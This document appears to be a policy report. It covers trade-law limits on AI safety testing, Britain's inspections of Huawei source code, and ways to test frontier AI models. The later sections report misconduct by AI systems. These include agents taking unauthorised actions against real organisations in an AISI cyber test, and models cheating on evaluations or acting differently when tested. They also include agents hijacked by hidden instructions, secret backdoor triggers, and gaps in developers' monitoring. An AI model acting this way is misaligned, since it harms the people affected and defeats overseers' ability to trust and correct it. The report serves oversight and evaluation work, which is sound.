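In December 2022, WTO panels rejected American security claims in several cases. The panels on steel and aluminium tariffs held that an emergency must be comparable to war in its effect on international relations. Another panel found that American differences with China over Hong Kong, though serious, weren't grave enough to justify a rule on labelling Hong Kong's goods. The United States appealed, but the WTO's appeals body couldn't hear the cases because the United States had blocked appointments to it. The rulings therefore never became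 binding, though they are still the best guide to how another panel might reason.

### One safety test, two developers

Suppose Canada required every frontier model to pass a test before Canadians could buy access to it. The test would measure how much the model helps with biological weapons and attacks on hospitals. Models from Anthropic and China's Moonshot AI would both have to take it. Suppose the US and Chinese governments then complained to the WTO that the test was a barrier to trade.

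Canada would have little hope of winning the American case with the GATS security exception. By autumn 2026 the two countries were charging duties of up to 50% on some of each other's goods and had suspended trade talks, but this is far short of war. The defence might be slightly stronger against China, although the Hong Kong ruling suggests that serious political differences aren't enough. The more basic problem in both cases is that Canada is worried about what a model can do, and a dangerous product isn't an emergency in international relations.

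The USMCA and the CPTPP have broader security exceptions, which don't list the circumstances in which they apply. If Canada demanded Anthropic's source code and the United States complained under the USMCA, Canada could argue more easily that the demand protected its essential security. Canada would still have to call an ally's product a security matter, and other countries could use the same argument against Canadian companies.

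The GATS exception for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health" suits the test better. Canada would need to show only a danger to life or health, not an emergency or a hostile government, and a model that helps someone spread a disease is clearly such a danger. The USMCA applies the same exception to its digital chapter. The exception would be harder to use for a test of whether a model helps fraudsters, but GATS has other exceptions for public order and for enforcing laws against fraud.

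Canada would also have to be even-handed. GATS forbids using the health exception for arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries in similar conditions, or as a disguised trade restriction. Brazil lost a case for this reason in 2007. It had banned imports of retreaded tyres, partly because mosquitoes that spread disease breed in waste tyres, but it exempted its neighbours in the Mercosur trade bloc. The WTO's appeals body accepted that the ban could be necessary for health, but rejected the exemption because it had nothing to do with health.

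Canada's safety threshold would have to depend on the model, so Canada couldn't exempt Anthropic because the United States is an ally, or Cohere because it is Canadian, if their models were as capable as Moonshot's. Banning Moonshot because Beijing might give it orders would be a security condition, which Canada would do better to put in a separate measure. Otherwise the ban could make the safety test look like a pretext for keeping Chinese companies out.

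### Proving that a test is necessary

To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO panels weigh how much it contributes to its goal against how much it restricts trade. They also ask whether the government could get the same protection while restricting trade less. For example, the United States might suggest that Canada accept tests run by developers or by American officials. Canada would then have to explain why relying on those tests would protect Canadians less.

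The case law allows a government to act before a disaster happens. In 2001 the appeals body upheld a French ban on asbestos, which Canada had challenged. It held that France could choose its own level of protection, didn't have to put a number on the risk, and could rely on a respected minority of scientists. In the Brazilian case, it accepted that a government could show a future benefit by reasoning from assumptions, if it had enough evidence for them.

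But asbestos had already killed many people, and nobody has comparable evidence for AI. Canada could point to AISI's hacking results and to the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, but these don't show how often such attacks would kill anyone, or how many deaths a test would prevent. Evidence on biological weapons is even harder to present, because the most convincing experiments might also help an attacker.

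Canada would also have to show that its own test makes a difference. One country's rules have limited effect, which reduces a single host country's incentive to impose a safety condition. That limited effect would also weaken Canada's legal case, except where the harm is to Canadian users.

The campaign group EDRi, in *Digital trade*, calls it "near-impossible" to prove that a measure restricts trade as little as possible. The asbestos ruling shows this is an exaggeration, but governments have lost most of the cases where they relied on general exceptions. Irion adds that the lack of international standards for governing algorithms increases the risk of losing, because a host country can't point to an accepted method. Canada could improve its chances by testing only the most capable models, accepting equivalent tests from other countries, and asking for source code only when it can't otherwise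 explain a problem found in testing.

### What treaties forbid and what trading partners threaten

A government may give up a digital rule that no court has found unlawful. In June 2025, as part of wider trade negotiations with the United States, Canada announced that it would abandon its digital services tax, which fell mainly on large American companies. The repeal became law in March 2026. The USMCA allows taxes on digital products if they are consistent with the rest of the agreement, and no panel had ruled that Canada's tax violated that condition. ICPA calls this a precedent for forcing a repeal without a formal case.

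The concession didn't produce a trade deal. Canada suspended the negotiations in August 2026, and Prime Minister Mark Carney told Parliament a month later that he would not reconsider the repeal.

Other governments have made vaguer promises. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU promised to help address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which would make online companies pay telecoms operators for carrying their traffic. In November 2025, South Korea agreed to ensure that its digital laws don't discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. These are political commitments with no treaty dispute procedure, and neither rules out safety tests for AI. In 2026, both governments went ahead with their safety rules for the most powerful models.

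The USMCA has been less secure since July 2026, when the United States declined to renew it in its current form. It now faces annual reviews until 2036, but its digital chapter is still binding. ICPA thinks the countries might eventually add a side letter on source code and model weights, though by October it had found no such proposal from any government. A letter that protected weights would settle the legal question in the developers' favour.

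Canada finished a public consultation in September on tracking serious AI incidents and monitoring AI agents. If Canada then passes a testing law, the United States could bring a case under Article 19.16, but would probably lose if Canada asked only to query the finished model. The United States could also threaten more tariffs without first persuading a trade panel.

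## How Britain inspected Huawei's code

Huawei agreed to show Britain its source code, so Britain didn't need a law or a trade treaty to read it. The company became prominent in Britain in 2004, when BT chose it for a major network upgrade, and it later won contracts with most of the other big operators. From 2015 to 2021, the board that supervised the inspections published an annual report on the inspectors' findings.

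### Who ran the centre

Huawei owned the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) and paid all its costs. But according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*, the centre's main obligation was to GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that the NCSC is part of. The inspectors had to be British and pass the same vetting as members of the intelligence services.

The managing director until 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ. Huawei wrote the job description for a successor, and GCHQ approved it. GCHQ officials and Huawei's head of cybersecurity interviewed the candidates and picked an executive from Microsoft. Huawei's headquarters confirmed the appointment.

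Few people had the right skills and could also get the clearance. Between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications and recruited eight people. It had 39 staff by the end of 2020.

In 2013 a parliamentary committee called for an urgent review of the centre and a stronger role for GCHQ. The government responded by creating the Oversight Board in early 2014. GCHQ's head of cybersecurity chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members included civil servants and executives from BT and Vodafone. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed.

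Every year the accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. It never found a major problem, but found some smaller ones. For example, Huawei had been setting the inspectors' bonuses without consulting the centre's managers, and in 2019 it received three reports on minor flaws before officials or operators did. The auditors didn't assess the quality of the inspections, which was GCHQ's job and later the NCSC's.

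American sanctions on Huawei then made it harder for the centre to buy testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate subsidiary that wasn't on the sanctions list.

### From source code to the phone companies

The NCSC, the operators and the centre agreed a programme of inspections each year. They prioritised equipment that an attacker could easily reach and where a flaw could do a lot of damage. Mobile base stations, which connect phones to the network, ranked as the biggest risk.

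Huawei sent the source code and the equipment to Banbury, where the inspectors carried out two kinds of evaluation. In a "product evaluation" they examined one product by itself, largely with automated tools. In a "solution evaluation" they recreated part of an operator's network, using the operator's real settings where possible, and looked for ways to attack it. Solution evaluations took much longer, so the inspectors did only a few each year. Product evaluations rose from 10 in 2015 to 42 in 2019, then fell to 24 in 2020 because of the pandemic.

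From 2012 the centre normally reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, as the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* explains. The NCSC assessed the risk to the country, the operators decided how to protect their networks, and Huawei was supposed to fix the product. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei until Britain had dealt with the danger, and did so in 2019.

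The Board had no power over what operators bought. One operator installed a Huawei text-messaging system despite problems with the evaluation, expecting to upgrade later to a version the centre could examine. It still hadn't upgraded when the Board published its *Annual Report 2018*.

### Matching the code to the product

A program called a compiler turns source code into a *binary*, the file that the equipment runs. Inspectors mostly read source code, so they have to check that the binary operators install in the network came from the code they read.

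Inspectors can compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the installed program if the supplier has a *reproducible build*, a process that turns the same source code into the same program every time.

Suppose Huawei sends the inspectors the source code for a router's login screen, which lets in anyone with the right password. They compile it and calculate the resulting file's fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes. It is like Alice's checksum but much harder to forge. Their file's fingerprint is 4A17, but the fingerprint of the program on an operator's router is C903.

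The program installed on the router might differ from the inspectors' build because it contains an extra line that lets in anybody who types the username "service", or because the compiler writes the time of day into every file it makes. To find out, the inspectors compile the same code again the next day and get 8E52, which doesn't match their first build. They therefore can't tell from the mismatch with the router whether its program contains extra code.

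Huawei then removes the time stamp from the process and supplies a new version of the router's program. These are the possible results, with invented fingerprints:

| Build process | Inspectors' first build | Inspectors' second build | Program on the router | What the inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a time stamp | 4A17 | 8E52 | C903 | Nothing |
| Without a time stamp | 71B0 | 71B0 | 71B0 | The router runs the code they read |
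| Without a time stamp | 71B0 | 71B0 | D26F | The router runs something else |

Inspectors learn little about an installed product by reviewing code that doesn't match the software running on it. A dishonest supplier could show them clean code and sell something different, and a disorganised one could accidentally ship an old version containing a flaw that the inspectors thought it had fixed.

A match shows only that the inspectors' findings apply to the product in use. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* points out that a match doesn't show that the program is any good.

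The centre aimed for a slightly looser standard called "binary equivalence", which allowed small differences between the files if the inspectors could explain them. It first tried to show binary equivalence in 2011 and failed, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code. The team had picked out the code for features that British operators had bought, so it may not have meant to hide anything. In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide all the code, and by the end of 2017 it had sent everything again. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

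Even with the full code, the inspectors usually couldn't reproduce Huawei's programs. Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its compilers were out of date or gave different results from the same source code. After a lot of work, Huawei and the centre got one broadband product to build reliably, but no British operator could install that version because it wasn't compatible with the rest of their networks.

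By the end of 2019 the inspectors had matched eight builds. Huawei promised to make matching possible for everything it sold to British operators from December 2020. The NCSC doubted this would last, because Huawei was doing it as a special project for Britain rather than as a normal part of making software.

### What the annual reports found

| Report | Overall judgement | Could inspectors match code to products? |
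|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | Not yet, though early work looked promising |
| 2017 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | No, and Huawei had sent only part of its code |
| 2018 | "Limited assurance" | One product, which nobody had installed |
| 2019 | "Limited assurance" | One product, which no operator could install |
| 2020 | "Limited assurance" | Eight builds |
| 2021 | "No overall improvement" in quality | Eight builds, with a promise to cover all new products |

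The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* said that Huawei's code had improved but was still below good industry practice. In its 2017 report, the Board again judged the risks sufficiently mitigated, although by then it knew about the missing code and the unreliable builds.

In 2018 the Board said for the first time that it could give only "limited assurance". It could not link the programs in the network to the code the inspectors had read. The NCSC had also found that an old operating system in many Huawei products would lose its normal support in 2020, often years before the products were due to be retired. ISPreview's *Gov Report Warns UK Telecoms May Face Security Risk from Huawei* (2018) reports that Huawei said it was "grateful for this feedback" and would address the problems.

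A year later the Board saw no material progress. In 2018 the inspectors had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. They had also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the newer of which was meant to include Huawei's improvements. The older one contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. When engineers discover a flaw in the library, they have to find and fix every copy. The newer software had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

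The inspectors also checked whether Huawei's programmers followed the company's own rules. Programs copy data from one part of memory to another, and if the data doesn't fit, an attacker may be able to take control of the computer. Huawei told its programmers to use "safe" copying functions, which check the size first. On a circuit board that handled traffic from outside, between 9% and 22% of the direct uses of copying functions were unsafe, depending on the type of function.

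Some programmers had even redefined a function with "safe" in its name so that it ran the unsafe version. Anyone skimming the code would have missed this. The Board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

The number of reported flaws rose significantly in 2019. The NCSC attributed this to better inspection methods and a few very badly written components, so the increase isn't evidence that Huawei's products were getting worse. The most serious flaws were in home broadband equipment, and operators had to take what the Board called "extraordinary action" to protect their networks. Huawei fixed the flaws, but its patch added a command that could switch off some of the product's other defences.

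By the time of the 2021 report, the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. During 2020 Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported to it, but its products still didn't meet the standard the NCSC expected.

### Bad engineering, probably not sabotage

The NCSC said in 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference. This seems plausible, because scattering 70 copies of a well-known library through a product would be a strange way to hide a back door. But the NCSC's statement covered only the defects that the inspectors had found. They could not rule out sabotage in code that Huawei hadn't sent, or in programs they couldn't match.

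Accidental flaws can also help a hostile state. An attacker who knew about one and could reach the equipment might read people's traffic or shut down part of the network. The NCSC added that most operators' networks had controls that made such attacks harder, and that it knew of no attack in Britain that had used the flaws found in 2019.

The inspectors set out to protect Britain from the Chinese state but mostly ended up investigating whether Huawei made good software. That is close to a safety question, so security inspections can produce information useful for safety.

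The annual reports cover only Huawei, which described itself as the only vendor operating under such a centre in a statement quoted by Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*. The NCSC compared Huawei's code with good industry practice, and the reports give no comparable results for its competitors. They therefore can't show how much safer an operator would have been with another supplier, though Huawei may well have been unusually careless. A government that cared mainly about safety would inspect every company that made similar equipment.

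### Why the defects lasted so long

British officials first told Huawei in 2010 to keep better track of the code and tools that went into each product. In 2016 the centre reported that this was still a problem, and Huawei rejected the findings. Two years later the inspectors found the same faults across the company's product lines. Huawei made significant improvements in 2019, but only for specific products used in Britain.

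Huawei had been promising better security since at least 2012, but the Board saw no improvement. In 2018 the company offered to spend $2 billion over five years to change how it made software. The Board welcomed the money but complained that it was only a budget for "as yet unspecified activities".

Huawei was better at fixing individual problems, though it took 18 months to start dealing with the old operating system after the NCSC found it. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019, and they dealt with another 35% in 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left about a quarter still to fix. Some of the delay was unavoidable because engineers often had to visit equipment in person. The Board called the progress during the pandemic "remarkable".

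The inspectors had little power to make Huawei fix problems faster. In an emergency the NCSC could tell Huawei how to fix a particular product, and it did so once in 2019, but it did not think this was a sustainable way to manage the risk. The Board supervised the centre in Banbury, not Huawei's engineering in China. Operators could have bought from another supplier, but the Board couldn't make them. In 2020 a contractual matter also limited the NCSC's discretion over which products the centre examined.

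Huawei could also satisfy British officials by making changes only for Britain. In 2019 the four British mobile operators were using five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station software. Huawei said these all came from one global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this and couldn't tell whether customers elsewhere were getting the same improvements. Fixes made only for Britain were enough to protect British networks but would do little for safety elsewhere.

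A government that wants inspections to improve safety should therefore decide in advance what will happen when inspectors find a defect. It could set a deadline for the repair and block new sales of the product if the company misses it. This threat would be more believable than a complete ban because the government could carry it out without removing equipment that people rely on. The inspectors should also check the repair, since Huawei's broadband patch created a new problem. For defects that come from the way a company works, the government would need to see better results over several versions of a product, as the Board asked of Huawei.

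### Did the inspections work?

The NCSC saw the discovery of so many problems as a sign that the arrangement was "working properly". Without the centre, British operators would have had the same flawed equipment and known much less about it. Operators could use the findings to decide which parts of their networks needed extra protection. The public learned a lot too. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), an analysis by an American law firm, calls the 2019 report the most detailed public statement of concern about Huawei's security that any government had made.

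Huawei paid for the centre's work, which the trade website Commsrisk therefore described as "supposedly independent". The inspectors still criticised Huawei repeatedly, and the Board's members, including Huawei's own executives, agreed the reports unanimously. Critics could reasonably suspect that the inspections made Huawei look safer than anyone had shown it to be, but these results don't support that suspicion very well.

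The Board's early assurances are harder to defend. For three years it told the government that the risks were sufficiently mitigated, while the inspectors worked from incomplete code that they couldn't match to the installed products. Operators kept installing the equipment, and officials could point to the centre as evidence that the risk was under control. Huawei could also use the reports in its defence. Its response to the 2021 report quoted the word "remarkable", which the Board had used to describe the replacement of old circuit boards, although the same report found no overall improvement in quality.

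Another problem with the NCSC's argument is that no result could count against the inspections, since finding defects would show that they are working and finding none would show that the product is fine. A better test is what changed because of the inspections. Huawei repaired many individual flaws and eventually made it possible to verify some of its products, but the NCSC never gained confidence in how the company developed software.

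The criticism is fairest for the years up to 2017. From 2018 the Board said openly what it could not assure, which gave operators and ministers a reason to be more careful with Huawei. The Board should have withheld assurance from the start, until the inspectors had all the code and could match it to the programs operators were using.

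## Testing what an AI model does

British inspectors examined Huawei's equipment mainly by reading its code line by line and checking that the code in use was the code they had read. A government can make the same kind of check on an AI model, and more easily. But reading a model line by line doesn't work, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. Testers have to run the model and see what it does, question the people who built it, and study its internal activity.

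### Matching the model to the test

Inspectors can calculate a *cryptographic fingerprint* of model weights, just as they can of a router's software. SHA-256, a common method, has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and there is no known way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

Suppose testers record the fingerprint of a model's weights when they test it. Three months later, they visit the data centre and calculate the fingerprint of the weights its servers are running. If the two match, the test results apply to the model in use. The testers don't need a reproducible build to show this, because they tested the same file that the servers load.

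Inspectors need access to the servers to check a model's fingerprint. If the model runs abroad, the developer could send the host country the old fingerprint while running something else, so the check is most useful when the model runs on servers in the host country. Even inside the data centre, inspectors have to confirm that they are measuring the weights the chips are using, not an unaltered copy kept for inspections.

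A match also leaves out everything around the weights that affects what customers get:

| Change after the test | Does the fingerprint change? | Does the behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further on hacking | Yes | Probably a lot |
| The developer stores the numbers less precisely to save money | Yes | Usually a little |
| The developer removes a separate filter that blocked dangerous requests | No | Customers get answers they couldn't get before |
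| A customer gives the model internet access | No | The model can do much more |

A rule that required a full set of tests after every change of fingerprint would apply to a developer that had taught its model to hack, but also to one that had only stored the model's numbers less precisely. The host could order a short repeat test first, and the full set only if the results differed. It should also fingerprint the filters and the standing instructions that the developer gives the model.

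Fingerprints are much less useful for tracing open-weight models. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), which investigated American companies' use of Chinese AI, warns that anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Adapting a model changes its fingerprint, so an official who finds the adapted version can't match it to the original. The committee contrasts this with Huawei's equipment, which operators could at least find and remove.

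### Why inspectors can't read a model

An inspector can find the line in an ordinary program that refuses entry to anyone with the wrong password, but an AI model has no such line for refusing to help a poisoner. The code that runs the model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and would look much the same if the model told the poisoner how to make a poison. Reading code is still useful for checking the ordinary software around the model, such as the filters and the systems that record what AI agents do.

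Deciding what to test is also difficult. Engineers usually assess a dangerous machine for a defined set of conditions, so they might approve a self-driving car only for dry motorways. Khlaaf argued in 2023 that general-purpose models had no such limits and too many possible uses for anyone to evaluate the risks properly. This is a strong argument against certifying a model as safe in general. Governments have since made the problem more manageable by choosing a few serious dangers, such as cyberattacks, and testing for each. But a model that does well in those tests could still be dangerous in ways nobody tested.

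### What the model is able to do

In a *capability test*, testers give the model tasks and count how many it completes, as AISI did with its hacking exercises. They can do this just by sending queries, but they learn more from a version without safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could have done.

A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since an attacker with better tools or more patience might get a better result from the same model. Failures are weaker evidence still when there are few attempts. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail ten times in a row in about 5% of tests, so ten failures don't rule out a success rate that high.

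In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 with ExploitBench, which gives a model a software flaw and measures whether it can develop a complete working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

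This was soon out of date as a measure of Chinese open-weight models in general. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, an American developer reported in September that the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete attacks by itself about as well as Claude Mythos Preview.

Models also become too capable for the tests. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks whose answers METR could check.

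To measure abilities like that, testers need tasks that take people several days, and ideally people to do them for comparison. In one newer test, MirrorCode, agents recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. METR (2026) wrote in its June progress report that current agents can finish some of these tasks that would take a person weeks.

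A host country can rely partly on testing tools and tasks built elsewhere. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. Writing good new tasks is the expensive part, and countries could divide that work.

### Whether the safeguards hold

Testers ask the model for things it should refuse, such as instructions for making malware. Then they try "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting around its refusals, and count how often it complies. They only need to be able to query the model, but they should test the product that customers get, including its filters. They should also count the harmless requests it refuses, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

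One round of testing before release isn't enough. A successful jailbreak reveals a flaw that the developer can try to fix, but if testers find none in two weeks, a large number of determined users may still find one in a year. A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of Anthropic's report, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers, the programs that look for dangerous requests.

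Safeguard tests are a poor guide to what a serious attacker could do with an open-weight model. The House committee estimates that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. A government should assume that criminals will do this, and focus more on what the model can do without its safeguards.

### What the model tends to do

A model may do something harmful that nobody asked for. To find out how often this happens, testers give the model a legitimate task in a realistic situation and read the transcript, which records its actions. They need enough access to set up the situation and see every step. Seeing the model's written reasoning also helps.

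AISI's July 2026 incident began as a test of ability but produced evidence of this kind. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, which was then standard for these tests, and its cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That percentage is much too high to dismiss as a freak result, but it isn't an estimate of how often customers would see such behaviour, because they use models for other tasks and with safeguards on.

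Transcripts also let testers judge how serious an incident is. METR grades incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, and by how deceptive it was. An agent that deletes the wrong file by mistake would score low on both.

Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If an agent does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks, testers would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If customers gave the agent a million tasks a day, it would happen about ten times daily. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a weakness that METR (2026) raised in its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage.

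### Training records and internal monitoring

Developers hold evidence that no outside tester can produce, such as records of what they rewarded during training and logs of what agents did inside the company. Reviewers need to see these records and talk with staff to understand them. For an early review, Anthropic gave METR internal materials and written answers, and let it interview key employees, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

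Reviewing a model's reasoning and questioning its developer can make ordinary test results more trustworthy. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating on the tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading.

Records are useful only if someone searches them properly. After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, including one with a fourth incident from January 2026, and widened the search to about 481 million. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The second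 search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The wider search is partly reassuring. Anthropic designed it and used its own model to do most of the reading, so an outsider would want to check a sample by hand. In July, a host country that requires companies to report incidents would have received a report of three, and nobody at the company would have known it was wrong.

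Live monitoring has gaps too. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's internal monitoring covered about half of the text its agents processed, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. If something goes wrong in the other half, reviewers may have nothing to examine. A host could reasonably ask what share of an agent's work the developer monitors, and whether the unmonitored share includes the riskiest work.

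### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* is the study of a model's internal activity, the numbers its network computes while working on a request. One method is to train a "probe". Researchers collect many statements from the model, including some they know are deliberate falsehoods, and record the activity behind each one. They look for a pattern that separates the falsehoods from the rest, check that it works on new examples, and then use it to flag other statements that may be deliberate falsehoods.

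Outsiders need the weights for this kind of testing, unless the developer runs their tools for them. Running the tools is easier for the developer to accept, because sharing the weights creates another copy that could be stolen.

A probe can give testers a reason to look more closely at an answer that seems innocent. A detection doesn't prove that the model is lying, because the same pattern might appear when the model writes fiction. If the probe detects nothing, the model may still be lying, because the researchers may have trained the probe on a different sort of lie. Interpretability can't yet serve the purpose for a model that code review served for Huawei's base stations, because no one can fully explain how a large model produces its answers.

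### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines most of these kinds of evidence to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Much of it concerns *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from this to be low. The limitations it listed included that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grew.

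METR published a review of that argument on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

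Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. A fuller investigation might have found better evidence of safety, or worse problems. Still, the review shows the value of access to internal documents, since a reader with only the public version would have rated the monitoring more highly.

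A government should be wary of relying on METR's agreement, because a model judged safe only because it can't do much damage may not be safe once it improves. METR found possible signs of this in November 2026, when it reviewed another section of the August report, on the risk that AI would take over AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger from models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have passed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A host that accepts such a review as proof of safety should give it a short expiry date.

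Outside reviewers can also catch plain mistakes. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also agreed with that report's conclusion, but partly because of evidence that had appeared since. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

METR's access has improved. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get office space, company hardware and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

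Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers to advance faster. That is a legitimate concern for safety as well as for profits, but the redactions leave a foreign government with little means of checking METR's conclusions. A host government that wanted to check them could ask for a few of its own cleared officials to read the full version.

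METR has also tried assessing several companies at once. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside a company might escape its control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR got access to the companies' best internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. METR now favours regular reviews of a whole company over tests of one model just before release, which makes sense because such reviews can also cover models that a company never releases.

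### American tests of Chinese models

The US government has tested AI models for security reasons. President Trump's AI Action Plan told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate Chinese frontier models and look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" arising from their use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, published the results for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in September 2025.

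CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, these were some of the findings:

| What CAISI tested | DeepSeek compared with the American models |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
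| Hijacking of agents | DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions |
| A common jailbreak | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading ones |

According to NIST, an attacker hijacks an AI agent by hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a website. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

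Most of these findings would be just as troubling if DeepSeek were based in an allied country such as Finland. A criminal can exploit an agent that obeys strangers' emails as easily as Chinese intelligence can, and the jailbreak result concerns misuse by anyone. Only the test of political narratives depends much on the developer's home country. NIST reports that CAISI repeated that kind of test on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and gave it a "CCP alignment score". As in Banbury, officials looking for a foreign state's influence found a good deal of poor workmanship.

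The tests leave some of the main security worries unanswered. CAISI ran the models on its own machines rather than through DeepSeek's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. That was the right way to find out what an American company would get by hosting the model itself, but it can't show what DeepSeek does with the messages people type into its app, or whether the Chinese government can read them.

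A developer could also train a model to misbehave only when it meets a secret trigger, for example by writing insecure code whenever a certain word appears in the request. Even a trigger of eight lower-case letters has 26⁸ possibilities, or about 209 billion, so testers who didn't know the word would be very unlikely to guess it. The House committee similarly warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. That concern is fair, but tests of American models have the same limit, and finding no trigger is poor evidence of whether a model has one.

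Politics may affect how governments present such results. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the DeepSeek evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", and NIST publicised a finding that one American model cost 35% less for similar performance. Officials in Canada or Japan, where American AI is also foreign, might suspect the US of promoting its own products. The measurements could still be right, and because DeepSeek publishes its weights, officials in other countries can check them by running their own tests.

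Some test results are useful for both security and safety. CAISI estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. An American official might read that as the size of the US lead over China, and for someone worried about misuse, it roughly indicates how soon anyone might be able to download a model with a dangerous ability found in today's best closed model.

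The table rates each tool for both purposes.

| Tool | Purpose | Access needed | Usefulness for security | Usefulness for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint check | Confirm that the weights in use are the ones that testers examined | The servers, or the weights file | High, if inspectors can reach the servers | High, but only alongside good tests |
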